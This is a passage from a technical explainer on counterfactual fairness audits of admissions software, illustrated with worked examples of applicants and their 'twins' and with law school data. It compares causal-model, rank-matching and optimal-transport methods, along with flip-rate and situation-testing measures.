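| Test score only | 3.5 | 1,280 | 2,680 | admit |
| Both | 3.7 | 1,280 | 2,760 | admit |

Race lowers Alicia's score by 180 points, 100 through the test and 80 through her grades, and she was 90 points short. A committee would find the software at fault if it objected only to the influence of race on test scores, but not if it objected only to the influence on grades. The test-only result would reverse if the true effect of race on the test were 85 points instead of 100, and an auditor who estimates that effect from a few hundred records could easily be off by 15 points.

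The software never receives Alicia's race. In a signal swap, an auditor changes only the name or the stated race on an application and compares the outputs. Alicia's total would be 2,580 both times, and every other applicant's total would stay the same. The software passes that test, but if the causal model is right, it rejected an applicant it would have admitted had she been white.

### When one file fits several twins

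The auditor can calculate Alicia's background variables exactly from her file by subtraction, because each equation has only one unknown. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, show that in such cases the auditor does not need to know how common the different background values are. Many records are too coarse to determine an applicant's background variables exactly.

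Suppose a file shows only whether an applicant graduated with honours. The auditor assumes one background variable, preparation, which is strong for half the students of each race and weak for the rest. Among Black students, 60% of those with strong preparation and 20% of those with weak preparation receive honours. Among white students, the figures are 80% and 40%. A Black applicant with honours then has a $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 75\%$ chance of having strong preparation. The white twin has the same preparation, so its chance of honours is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 70\%$.

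This result looks wrong. The applicant has honours, and the model gives white students better odds of honours at either level of preparation, yet her white twin has a 30% chance of not getting them. This happens because the auditor kept the applicant's preparation but redrew her luck. To make the comparison fair, the auditor can also redraw her luck under her actual race, which gives her a 50% chance of honours against the twin's 70%. Or the auditor can treat luck as another background variable that the twin shares. If luck that is good enough for a Black student is always good enough for an equally prepared white one, the twin is certain to have honours, and the applicant's race made no difference to hers. Race then affects only Black applicants without honours, some of whom would have had them if they were white.

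### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor, ordered by how much the builder must assume. An auditor constructing twins faces the same choice.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded facts that are not causal descendants of race. The builder has to know which facts those are, but doesn't need to write equations or construct a counterfactual twin. An admissions file may contain hardly any such facts.

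Level 2 adds background variables that influence the recorded facts without fully determining them, like preparation in the honours example. Modellers use the applicant's file to infer a probability for each value of the background variable, and the predictor uses those probabilities. They have to choose the variable based on knowledge of the subject matter.

At Level 3, the background variables and the equations together determine every recorded fact. The usual version adds an error term to each equation, as in Alicia's case, and uses the errors as inputs to the predictor. This draws the most information from a file because it keeps everything about Alicia's 3.5 and 1,180 that the model does not attribute to race. But the auditor has to assume that her 80 extra test points would still have been 80 if she were white.

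Even Level 1 can go wrong if the causal graph is missing an arrow. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and only a tenth of the people in the data belong to the minority group. With so few minority members, an analyst may miss the arrow from race to education and treat education as safe to use. In the paper's equations, a predictor that reports a person's education differs by exactly one unit between that person and the twin, but the analyst's graph implies no difference. A college with few Black applicants could make the same mistake about an entry in its files.

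Different equations can fit the same observations, so more data will not always reveal such errors. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experimental data on every variable would not generally show which equations are right. They advise testing a model's testable implications and treating the rest as provisional conjecture.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on records of American law students. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which administers the LSAT entrance exam, had collected the data for a study of who passes the bar exam. The study was mainly a response to rumours that pass rates were so low among candidates of colour that some potential applicants doubted whether a legal education was worth the investment (LSAC, 1998). The study followed students who entered law school in autumn 1991. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) puts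 the full dataset at 27,478 students. Kusner and colleagues used 21,790 of them, from 163 law schools, with their race, sex, LSAT score, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and first-year law school average.

Everyone in these records had already enrolled at a law school. If schools had judged Black and white applicants by different standards, the gap in test scores among enrolled students would differ from the gap among applicants. An auditor of an admissions system therefore could not apply effects of race estimated from these records to applicants without adjustment.

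The task was to predict a student's first-year average from the other information. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influenced the LSAT score, the GPA and the first-year average alike, which left no recorded fact for a Level 1 predictor. For Level 2 they assumed a single background variable, the student's knowledge $K$, and wrote

$$G \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_1 + \beta_1 K + \gamma_1 R + \delta_1 S,\ \sigma)$$
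$$L \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\alpha_2 + \beta_2 K + \gamma_2 R + \delta_2 S}\big)$$
$$F \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_3 K + \gamma_3 R + \delta_3 S,\ 1)$$
$$K \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where $G$ is the GPA, $L$ the LSAT score, $F$ the first-year average, $R$ race and $S$ sex. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the Poisson is a standard distribution for counts. Each $\alpha$ is a starting level, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the weights of knowledge, race and sex, which the researchers estimated from the data. The spread of grades that the model leaves unexplained is $\sigma$. A student with high grades and a high LSAT score for his or her race and sex probably has a high $K$. The Fair K predictor uses only this estimate of knowledge.

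For Level 3, Kusner and colleagues predicted each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone and kept the errors, just as the auditor kept Alicia's 0.3 and 80. The Fair Add predictor uses those two errors. They compared both fair predictors with an ordinary predictor called Full and one called Unaware that leaves out race and sex. They fitted all four on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

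| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | the parts of GPA and LSAT not explained by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual first-year grades, on a standardised scale. Fair K's error is about 6% larger than Full's, and Fair Add's is about 5% larger. Even Full's error is close to 0.9 points on that scale, so the differences are small partly because these files contain little information about first-year grades.

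Kusner and colleagues also audited Full and Unaware. They assumed the fitted knowledge model was true and used it to generate students with their original race and sex, and again with one of those attributes changed. In the honours example, this corresponds to redrawing the luck for both versions of a student. They then plotted the predicted first-year averages for Black, Asian and Mexican students beside those for the same students as white, and the averages for women beside those for the same women as men. If a predictor is fair, the two curves in each plot should coincide. For Full, they separated in every comparison except the one for sex. Unaware showed a similar pattern, but its curves were closer together. Sex made little difference because the fitted model gave it little influence on either GPA or LSAT, where its weight was 1.1 for both men and women.

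The audit therefore used data simulated from the fitted model, so it shows how the two predictors would treat students if the knowledge model were true. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues respond to the complaint that such a test favours their own method. They write that machine learning researchers usually assess causal methods by simulation, and that they wanted to see how the method behaves with limited data when its assumptions hold. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm but poor evidence about actual law students. Once the model contains a sizeable effect of race on GPA and LSAT, a predictor built from those two scores is almost bound to fail, and the experiment mainly measures the size of the failure.

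Even if the audit's curves coincided, that would not prove that a predictor is fair, because some students' gains can cancel out others' losses. It is also unclear from the description whether the same trained predictor scored both sets of simulated students, so part of the separation between the curves could come from retraining.

The most important assumption is that knowledge is independent of race. In Marcus's equations, race affected his preparation. The knowledge model has no arrow from race to knowledge, so if worse schools left some Black students knowing less, the model treats the resulting loss of marks as a direct effect of race on GPA and LSAT. $K$ is then closer to what a student would have known without that disadvantage than to what the student knows. This suits an auditor who wants the total effect of race. A committee that accepts race's effect through preparation could not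 use the model, because the model cannot separate that effect from bias in the test.

Researchers still use this background variable. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers it by the same method, for Black and white students only, and warns that bias may persist if the inferred ability is still entangled with race. In that experiment, Fair K had an error of 1.086, compared with 1.054 for a method that adjusts the output of an ordinary regression. *FairPFN* (2025) changes the graph by adding arrows from undergraduate grades to the LSAT and from the LSAT to first-year grades, on the grounds that this order of events is plausible. Race then affects first-year grades both directly and through the earlier results, so the same student has a different twin on this graph than on the original.

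### Matching ranks within groups

An auditor can avoid choosing a formula for each equation by preserving the applicant's rank. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, work this out for a lender and a borrower's sex, but the method carries over directly to admissions. If Alicia's grades are better than those of 60% of Black applicants, the auditor gives her twin a grade average better than those of 60% of white applicants. In symbols, the twin's grade average $\tilde g$ satisfies

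$$P(G \ge g \mid A = 1) = P(G \ge \tilde g \mid A = 0)$$

If grades also influence test scores, the next step takes them into account. The auditor finds Alicia's rank on the test among Black applicants with her grade average, then looks up the score at the same rank among white applicants with the twin's grade average:

$$P(T \ge t \mid G = g, A = 1) = P(T \ge \tilde t \mid G = \tilde g, A = 0)$$

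The auditor goes through the file, dealing with causes before their effects. Plečko and Meinshausen let the committee keep some descendants of race at their actual values, such as choice of department in the Berkeley case. They call these resolving variables.

The method can give a different twin from the one Alicia had before. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the same averages as in her equations, but the standard deviation is 100 among Black applicants and 50 among white applicants. Alicia's score is 0.8 standard deviations above the Black average. A twin of the same rank is 0.8 standard deviations above the white average, at 1,240 instead of 1,280. If only the test score changes, the twin's total is 2,640, and the software now rejects the twin too. In this case, the additive equation would produce white twins whose scores were twice as spread out as those of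 real white applicants, which would be a sign of a problem with the equation.

Rank matching assumes that Alicia's rank among otherwise similar applicants would stay exactly the same if her race changed, an assumption Plečko and Meinshausen call quantile preservation. No data can show whether it would. A student who ranks high because she thrives as an outsider might rank lower if she belonged to the majority. Plečko and Meinshausen also assume that nothing else in the model causes race and that the background variables are independent of one another.

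They acknowledge that quantile preservation cannot be verified. If it is false, the college loses the guarantee for any particular applicant. But they prove that when the committee excuses no variables, a classifier trained on the adjusted files still satisfies demographic parity, because the adjusted files have the same distribution in each group.

For matching ranks to recover the true twin, Zhang and colleagues require each recorded fact to rise strictly with a single unrecorded factor, whatever the person's race and other recorded circumstances. This is a weaker assumption than additive errors, since the factor may be worth more points in one group than in the other. Matching can fail when there are two factors. Suppose one Black applicant scored 1,180 through talent and another through expensive coaching, and that coaching would have helped white students less. The two applicants have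 the same rank, so they receive the same twin, although their scores as white students would have differed.

### Matching whole groups by optimal transport

Optimal transport dispenses with the graph as well. De Lara and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two distributions as piles of sand and look for a plan to turn one pile into the other. In an admissions audit, one pile holds the records of Black applicants and the other those of white applicants. Among all the plans that reproduce the second pile exactly, the auditor picks the one that moves the records the least:

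$$\min_{T} \int \lVert x - T(x) \rVert^2 \, dP(x)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of Black applicants' records, $x$ is one record and $T(x)$ is its match in the white distribution. With one variable, $T$ matches records by rank. With several, the match is a compromise across all of them and can depend on their units, because a grade average from 0 to 4 adds almost nothing to a distance that also includes a test score in the hundreds.

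De Lara and colleagues compared the two kinds of twin on the law school data. A linear causal model, like Alicia's, shifts every Black student's GPA and LSAT by the same amounts, and some of the resulting white twins had GPAs above the maximum of 4.0. Optimal transport avoids most of these impossible records because it has to reproduce the white students' distribution, but it matched students with unusual records poorly because the data included few others like them.

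Like rank matching, the method requires that none of the other variables cause race and that no hidden factor influence both race and the rest of the file. If this condition holds, the records Black applicants would have had if they were white have the same distribution as the actual white records. The condition fails for Dana, whose mother's race also affected the family's savings, unless the auditor changes the mother's race too. It can also fail in a pool of applicants if Black and white students have different reasons for deciding whether to apply.

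Even when the condition holds, we can learn from the data only what the twins look like as a group, not which twin belongs to which applicant. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport finds the right pairs when the true equations are linear with additive errors, and in some other cases. They also give an example where it fails. In admissions terms, race has no effect on grades but changes the test score by an amount that depends on the square of the grade average. The true twin has the same grades as the applicant, but optimal transport produces different pairs.

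A college could exploit this freedom to choose the pairing. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity also passes the counterfactual test under some pairing of the groups. The college in the earlier example admits 15% of white applicants on their records and 15% of Black applicants by lottery. If an auditor pairs every admitted Black applicant with an admitted white one, and every rejected Black applicant with a rejected white one, both members of each pair receive the same decision. De Lara and colleagues call this fair-washing and argue that whoever chooses the pairing must be able to justify it.

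Some evidence suggests that transport gives results close to those of a causal model. *FlipTest* (2019) compares the two methods on the law school data, using a classifier that predicts whether a student will finish the first year in the top half of the class. The researchers estimated the transport plan from 1,008 Black and 14,649 white students, using a neural network because exact plans changed too much from sample to sample. When their race changed, 811 Black students moved from the predicted bottom half to the top with twins from Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model, and 835 did with transport twins. Nobody moved the other way under either method.

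The last result was inevitable because the classifier had originally placed no Black student in the top half. Although the totals were similar, changing race raised the LSAT by an average of 1.88 standard deviations in the causal model and 1.43 under transport. A scholarship with a higher cut-off might therefore have gone to many of the causal twins and far fewer of the transport twins.

### Sequential transport on the law school data

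*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) brings the causal graph back into optimal transport. The method orders the variables so that causes come before effects, then transports them one at a time, each conditional on its causes. Each step involves a single variable, so it amounts to matching ranks, which an auditor can explain to a committee. The method is close to Plečko and Meinshausen's and differs mainly in how it estimates the distributions.

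For the law school data, they assumed that race affects undergraduate GPA and the LSAT, and that GPA also affects the LSAT. They trained two classifiers to predict whether a student's first-year average would be above the median. One, the aware classifier, received race as an input. *Sequential Transport*, a chapter of their companion e-book, follows the first three Black students in the dataset. LSAT scores are on the scale in use at the time.

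| Student | GPA and LSAT | Twin's GPA and LSAT | Unaware: student → twin | Aware: student → twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 and 29 | 3.2 and 37 | 30% → 49% | 13% → 51% |
| 2 | 3.2 and 19 | 3.5 and 28.5 | 21% → 38% | 9% → 42% |
| 3 | 2.6 and 23 | 3.1 and 31.5 | 20% → 38% | 9% → 41% |

The percentages are the predicted chances of an above-median first year. The three twins gain 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in GPA, whereas Alicia's equations would give them all the same gain. The unaware classifier does not receive race, so its whole gap comes through GPA and the LSAT. The aware classifier's gap is about twice as wide because it also lowers the students' predicted chances for being Black.

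Across all Black students, the average gap was 18 percentage points for the unaware classifier and 37 for the aware one. Fernandes Machado and colleagues repeated the calculation with ordinary optimal transport, which gave the same averages, and with Plečko and Meinshausen's software, which gave 19 and 38.

This agreement on the average gap is weaker evidence than it appears. If a method transforms the Black students' records so that, as a group, they exactly match the white students' records, the average gap must equal the average prediction for white students minus the average prediction for Black students, no matter who is paired with whom. Methods could therefore produce the same average while disagreeing about every individual twin. The plotted paths of three students are better evidence. Sequential transport and Plečko and Meinshausen's method gave these students similar twins, but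 both methods rely on the same graph and on preserving ranks.

The applicant's twin depends on the causal graph. In a simulation by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, a person in the disadvantaged group had a score of 18%. The twin's score was 61% if the first of two features influenced the second, and 56% if the influence ran the other way. They also note that the estimates become less reliable as the number of causes per variable grows. An auditor ranking Alicia among Black applicants with her grades, type of school and family income may find only a handful of people to compare her with.

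## Measuring the gap between applicants and their twins

An auditor who has built a twin's file can run the classifier on it and compare the result with the applicant's. A pool of applicants produces hundreds or thousands of such pairs, and the auditor has to decide how to summarise them, because the same software can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Score gaps and tolerances

Let $s_i$ be the score of applicant $i$ and $s_i'$ the score of the twin. The individual score gap is

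$$\Delta_i = s_i' - s_i$$

Alicia's total was 2,580 and her twin's was 2,760, so her gap is 180 points. If her file had been consistent with several twins, she would have several possible gaps, each with its own probability.

Whether race changed the decision depends on both the size of the gap and how far the applicant was from the cut-off. Alicia was 90 points short, so a gap of 180 points was enough to get her twin in. An applicant 300 points short could have the same gap, and the software would reject both that applicant and the twin.

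*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an earlier version of its method that ignored the cut-off and rated each decision by how much of the explanation for the applicant's score came from protected attributes. On real data, this rating was worse than guessing at identifying the decisions that would change without those attributes. It got 0.265 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect rating gets 1. The size of the change in the applicant's score without those attributes did much better, at 0.963, but it had an advantage because the method uses the same change to determine which decisions would be different.

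Exact equality is a demanding standard for scores that run into the thousands, so some researchers allow a tolerance. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) takes its version from work by Russell and colleagues in 2017. A classifier is approximately fair if, for every file and every other race $a'$,

$$\big|\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} - \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}\big| \le \delta$$

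where $\delta$ is the largest gap the auditor will accept. With a tolerance of 10 points, Alicia's software clearly fails. But software that stays within 10 points for everyone can still reject an applicant who is five points short and admit the twin. A small $\delta$ does not guarantee few changed decisions if many applicants fall just below the cut-off.

### Flip rate and net gap

Suppose an auditor runs a college's software on 200 Black applicants and on their white twins, with these invented results:

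| | Twin admitted | Twin rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant admitted | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Applicant rejected | 36 | 110 | 146 |
| Total | 86 | 114 | 200 |

Let $D_i$ equal 1 if the software admits applicant $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $D_i'$ be the same for the twin. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[D_i \ne D_i'] \qquad\qquad \text{net gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (D_i' - D_i)$$

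where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The decision changes for 36 + 4 = 40 applicants, so the flip rate is 20%. The software admits 27% of the applicants and 43% of their twins, so the net gap is 16 points.

The flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of change (18% + 2% = 20%), and the net gap is the difference between them (18% − 2% = 16%). The net gap can therefore never exceed the flip rate, and it can be much smaller. If the 40 changed decisions had split evenly, the net gap would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 20%.

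Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use a separate rate for each direction of change. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected applicants whose twins are admitted, here 36 out of 146, or 25%. A college that wants to know how many of its rejections depended on race would need this rate. The negative switch rate is the share of admitted applicants whose twins are rejected, here 4 out of 54, or 7%.

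Medical statisticians have the same problem with treatments that help some patients and harm others. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses the term "fraction negatively affected" for the share of people a treatment makes worse off. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that this share can be sizable even when the average effect is zero, and that data, even from an experiment, can only set limits on it. In the admissions example, rates of 27% and 43% are compatible with as few as 32 changed decisions, if all are in the same direction, and as many as 140, if none of the 54 admitted applicants has an admitted twin. The figure of 40 depends on how the auditor matched each applicant with a twin.

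For software that produces a shortlist instead of applying a cut-off, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts the candidates who enter or leave the top $K$ places when their details change. But if the auditor ranks all 200 twins against one another, as many will enter the fixed-length list as leave it, so the net gap will be zero whatever the software does. The auditor can avoid this by replacing one applicant at a time and leaving the rest of the pool unchanged.

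### Comparing neighbours as well as twins

One applicant and her twin are weak evidence in a dispute because the pair might be an exception. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, note that courts often want some measure of uncertainty, and propose comparing two groups of real applicants. For Alicia, the auditor finds the $k$ Black applicants whose files are most like hers and the $k$ white applicants whose files are most like her twin's. To measure how alike two files are, the auditor puts every entry except race on a common scale and averages the differences.

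The auditor then compares the share of rejections near Alicia, $p_c$, with the share near her twin, $p_t$:

$$\Delta p = p_c - p_t$$

If $\Delta p$ is above zero, or above some other limit chosen in advance, Alicia has a possible case of discrimination. The case is statistically significant at the 5% level if the limit also lies below

$$\Delta p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{k}}$$

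Suppose the college rejected 12 of the 15 Black applicants nearest Alicia and 6 of the 15 white applicants nearest her twin. Then $\Delta p$ is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and the expression above comes to about 0.13. That is more than zero, so the difference is significant.

Plain situation testing, an older method, centres both groups on Alicia's own file. It compares her with white applicants who also have a 3.5 and a 1,180, so it does not account for any effect of race on those results.

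Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the methods on the 21,790 law students from Kusner and colleagues' experiment, using a causal model from the same source. They invented an admissions rule for a top law school, which admits anyone for whom

$$0.6 \times \text{GPA} + 0.4 \times \text{LSAT} > 20.8$$

The rule admits 505 students. GPA has the larger weight, but it only goes up to 4, while LSAT scores go up to 48. A student with a perfect GPA still needs more than 46 on the LSAT to be admitted, so the audit mostly measures the effect of race on LSAT scores.

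About 3,500 of the students were not white. The table gives the number of them for whom each method found possible discrimination, with the statistically significant cases in brackets.

| Method | $k=15$ | $k=50$ | $k=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 33 (28) | 61 (45) | 78 (61) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 (244) | 337 (323) | 503 (494) |
| Student against twin only | 231 (190) | 231 (231) | 231 (231) |

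With groups of 15, choosing white applicants who resemble the twin instead of the student yields nearly eight times as many cases. The increase from left to right is harder to interpret, because larger groups include people less like the student or the twin, and $\Delta p$ approaches the overall difference in rejection rates between white and non-white students. If the groups included everybody, every non-white student would count as a case. The 503 cases at $k=250$ are therefore weaker evidence about individuals than the 256 at $k=15$.

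The method can also find discrimination by a classifier that makes the same decision for the applicant and the twin. Suppose the software rejects both, but the twin is just below the cut-off and the applicant is far below it. Many of the twin's white neighbours will get in, while the applicant's neighbours won't. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a classifier can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate.

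In their simulated loan data, with $k=15$ and with the applicant and twin included in their groups, the method flagged 420 women. The direct comparison with a male twin had flagged 376 of them. For the other 44, the bank approved everyone in the group around the twin, including the twin. Each of these women received the same decision as her twin, so the bank must have approved her too. The method flagged them because the bank refused some of the women near them. That may be good evidence of a pattern, but only the women who were refused have a complaint.

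The approach is most useful to an auditor who has only past decisions and can't run the software on a twin's file. It measures uncertainty from the choice of neighbours but not from the causal model, which could have given the twin the wrong attributes. The usual formula for the interval also works poorly for small groups. In one loan case, the bank refused everyone in the woman's group and approved everyone in the twin's, so the interval had zero width even though it was based on just 32 decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that exact methods exist for small samples.

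The researchers also tested race and sex together. When they tested the two attributes separately, with groups of 15, they found only 8 non-white women who were possible cases on both. When they treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute, the number rose to 130. Part of the increase follows from the definitions, since a woman had to be a possible case in two tests to be among the 8 and in only one to be among the 130. Still, a college could miss most of these women if it audited race and sex separately and looked only for applicants who were possible cases on both.

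### Distances between groups

Many studies report a simpler measure, the distance between two groups' predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it for two groups of equal size, an auditor sorts each group's predictions, pairs them by rank and averages the differences.

One study compared three kinds of model on four sets of student records. One kind used the protected attribute, one left it out, and one followed Kusner and colleagues' methods for building a fair predictor.

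| Records | Protected attribute | Attribute used | Attribute left out | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law students | race and sex | 1.034 | 0.469 | 0.129 |
| Open University students | disability | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Portuguese pupils, mathematics | sex | 0.725 | 0.736 | 0.116 |
| Portuguese pupils, Portuguese | sex | 0.753 | 0.634 | 0.105 |

In the law school data, leaving out race and sex removes about half the distance, and the fair model removes most of the rest. Leaving out sex does not reduce the distance for the mathematics predictions. Kim and Kim also compare the rows and call the law school data the most unfair to begin with. But the rows are in different units, because the models predict first-year law grades, the chance of passing a course and final school marks.

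These distances compare groups of scores, so they can miss differences between applicants and their own twins. Suppose two Black applicants score 60 and 80, and their white twins score 80 and 60, respectively. The distance is zero because the two sets of scores are identical, but each applicant differs from the twin by 20 points. Pairing scores by rank gives the smallest possible average difference. If the twins' scores have the same distribution as those of real white applicants, the average gap between applicants and their twins is therefore at least as large as the distance. A large distance is then a reason to worry, but the average gap may be large even when the distance is small.

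Kim and Kim found that the fair models usually predicted less well. For the law students, the typical error of a linear model rose from 0.85 to 0.90. For the mathematics pupils, it doubled, from 2.03 to 4.17. Kim and Kim infer that the pupils' results depend heavily on sex, but leaving out sex alone hardly changed the error. More likely, the error rose because the fair model had to predict final marks without the marks from the two earlier periods. Those marks were excluded because an algorithm had inferred a causal graph from the records of 395 pupils in which sex affected study time, which affected marks in the first period.

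### The dispute over demographic parity

An auditor could do without the causal model if equal treatment of groups guaranteed equal treatment of applicants and their twins. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are practically the same, and they offer a proof in each direction.

A counterfactually fair classifier satisfies demographic parity if the background variables have the same distribution in every racial group. Each applicant has the same chance of admission under either race, so a group's average chance is also the same under either race. Because the distribution of background variables is the same across groups, their admission rates must then be equal.

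Silva accepts this for the basic definition if the classifier's inputs come only from background variables that are independent of race. It can fail if the classifier uses a fact that is associated with race but not caused by it. Suppose a college favours applicants from rural counties, where fewer Black applicants live, and the auditor's graph has no arrow from race to county. Every twin lives in the same county as the applicant, so the classifier passes even though it admits the groups at different rates. The proof also assumes that the classifier can use the background variables themselves. Kusner and colleagues had noted that parity need not follow if a person's race and file leave those variables uncertain. This may be one reason the distance for the fair law school model was 0.129 and not zero.

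In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a trivial change can make any classifier that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. They define the applicant's background variable as the original classifier's output, then build a new classifier that reports this variable. Changing the applicant's race does not change the background variable, so the new classifier's output stays the same.

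Silva rightly objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything in the applicant's file. At the college that admits Black applicants by lottery, Rosenblatt and Witter's construction gives a losing applicant and her white twin the same background variable, "rejected", without determining what her record would have been as a white student. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they are free to build a causal model of their choice. De Lara and colleagues warned that this freedom could lead to fair-washing.

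Silva also gives a counterexample. Suppose a college scores each applicant by how far the test score $X$ lies from the average for the applicant's race, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

This adjustment is close to one of the simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend. If test scores follow a bell curve in each group, the adjusted scores have the same distribution for every race, so parity holds. Suppose the college admits everyone above 0.8. A Black applicant whose adjusted score is 1 gets in. Her twin's chance depends on the cross-world correlation, which is how closely a person's unexplained performance as a Black student would match that person's performance as a white student. If the correlation is 1, the twin also scores 1 and gets in. If it is 0.5, the twin's expected score is 0.5 and the chance of admission is only about 36%. The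 college's records would look the same under either correlation.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when a group measure can stand in for the comparison with twins. The answer depends on why race and the outcome are associated in the data. Their three main cases could arise in admissions as follows:

| Why race and success are associated | Group measure equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
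|---|---|
| Race affects the marks that record success, but not success itself | Demographic parity |
| Race and success both affect who appears in the records | Equalized odds: equal admission rates among those who would succeed, and among those who would not |
| Race and the rest of the file both affect who appears in the records | Calibration: in each group, the same share of those predicted to succeed do succeed |

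A fair classifier can appear unfair when judged by the wrong measure. Anthis and Veitch added an invented protected attribute to a set of income records and simulated each kind of bias. When the bias was in the recorded outcome, their counterfactually fair model had a demographic parity gap of only 0.0005 but a calibration gap of 0.82.

The equivalences rest on strong assumptions. Race must have no effect on success itself, which rules out Marcus's case if his preparation affects how well he does at college. The causal effects also must not cancel exactly. Silva's adjusted score breaks that condition because it subtracts exactly the effect of race on the average, so his counterexample does not contradict the equivalences. For most colleges, then, unequal admission rates are a reason to look for an effect of race, but equal rates do not show that applicants and their twins get the same decisions.

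### Differences that have nothing to do with race

Some software can give different answers for the same file. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented medical cases, without changing anything about the patient. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A language model that reads admissions essays could have the same problem, and an auditor would then find different decisions for some applicants and their twins even if race had no effect.

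If the software admits an applicant with probability $p$, two runs on the same file disagree with probability $f = 2p(1-p)$. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this the instability floor. With $p'$ and $f'$ for the twin,

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + f') + (p' - p)^2$$

Suppose the software admits an applicant 50% of the time and the twin 60% of the time. The floors, the rates at which two runs on the same file disagree, are 50% for the applicant and 48% for the twin. The expected flip rate between the two files is the average of the floors, 49%, plus the squared difference in admission rates, 1%, for a total of 50%. This equals the applicant's own floor, so the flip rate doesn't reveal an effect that lowers the applicant's chance of admission by ten percentage points.

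The direction of the flips is more informative. In the table of 200 applicants, 36 decisions favoured the twin and 4 favoured the applicant. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million audits. This test can still miss effects that cancel out across applicants, so an auditor who wants to know about individuals must run each file many times. For comparing several races at once, *AgentFairBench* (2026) measures the range of scores across six groups, and warns that the auditor must compare it with the range that chance produces across the same number of versions.

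Software that always gives the same answer to the same file can still owe that answer to the accidents of its training data. Lee and colleagues trained their ranking model on 1,000 random resamples of three years of applications to a selective engineering-focused university, then ranked the next year's 15,540 applicants with each version. For each applicant, they calculated the chance that two versions would agree about whether the applicant belonged in the top fifth:

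$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2M_0M_1}{M(M-1)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of versions, $M_1$ the number that put the applicant in the top fifth and $M_0$ the number that did not. Applicants count as consistent if their self-consistency is at least 0.95. By this standard, 9% were consistently in the top fifth and 60% were consistently outside it. For the other 31%, the result depended on which version the university happened to train. Removing race from the inputs lowered the share consistently in the top fifth to 5% and raised the share with inconsistent results to 42%.

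An auditor can use the same method to test whether a gap is a lasting feature of the model's design. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 versions put an applicant in the top fifth, and 950 put her twin there. Her race lowers her chance of being in the top fifth by 15 percentage points, but she and her twin get different results in only 150 to 250 of the versions, so an auditor who tested just one would probably miss the effect. But only the version that the college uses affects the applicant. If that version ranks her twin in the top fifth and leaves her out, it has failed in her case, even if most of the others would have treated them alike.

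## Checking how far the result depends on assumptions the data cannot test

An auditor cannot learn whether a twin's file is right by running the software on it. Alicia's twin had a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 1,280 because the auditor assumed that she would have beaten the average white applicant by exactly as much as she beat the average Black one. Other assumptions would give her a different twin, and no possible data could distinguish some of them from the auditor's.

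### Why an experiment could not settle it

If an experiment assigned race at random at birth, the experimenter could later compare the average test scores of people who grew up Black and people who grew up white. The difference would be the average effect of race on those scores. But each person would grow up as only one race, so nobody could observe the score the same person would have had as the other.

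Silva shows the problem with two equations. In $X = A + \varepsilon$, a person has one error term, which stays the same whatever the value of $A$. In $X = A + \varepsilon_A$, the person has a separate error for each value of $A$, and all the errors have the same bell-shaped distribution. Within each group, the two equations give the same distribution of scores, with or without an intervention, so no experiment can distinguish them. But the first equation determines the twin's score exactly, while under the second the twin's score depends on the cross-world correlation, $\rho$.

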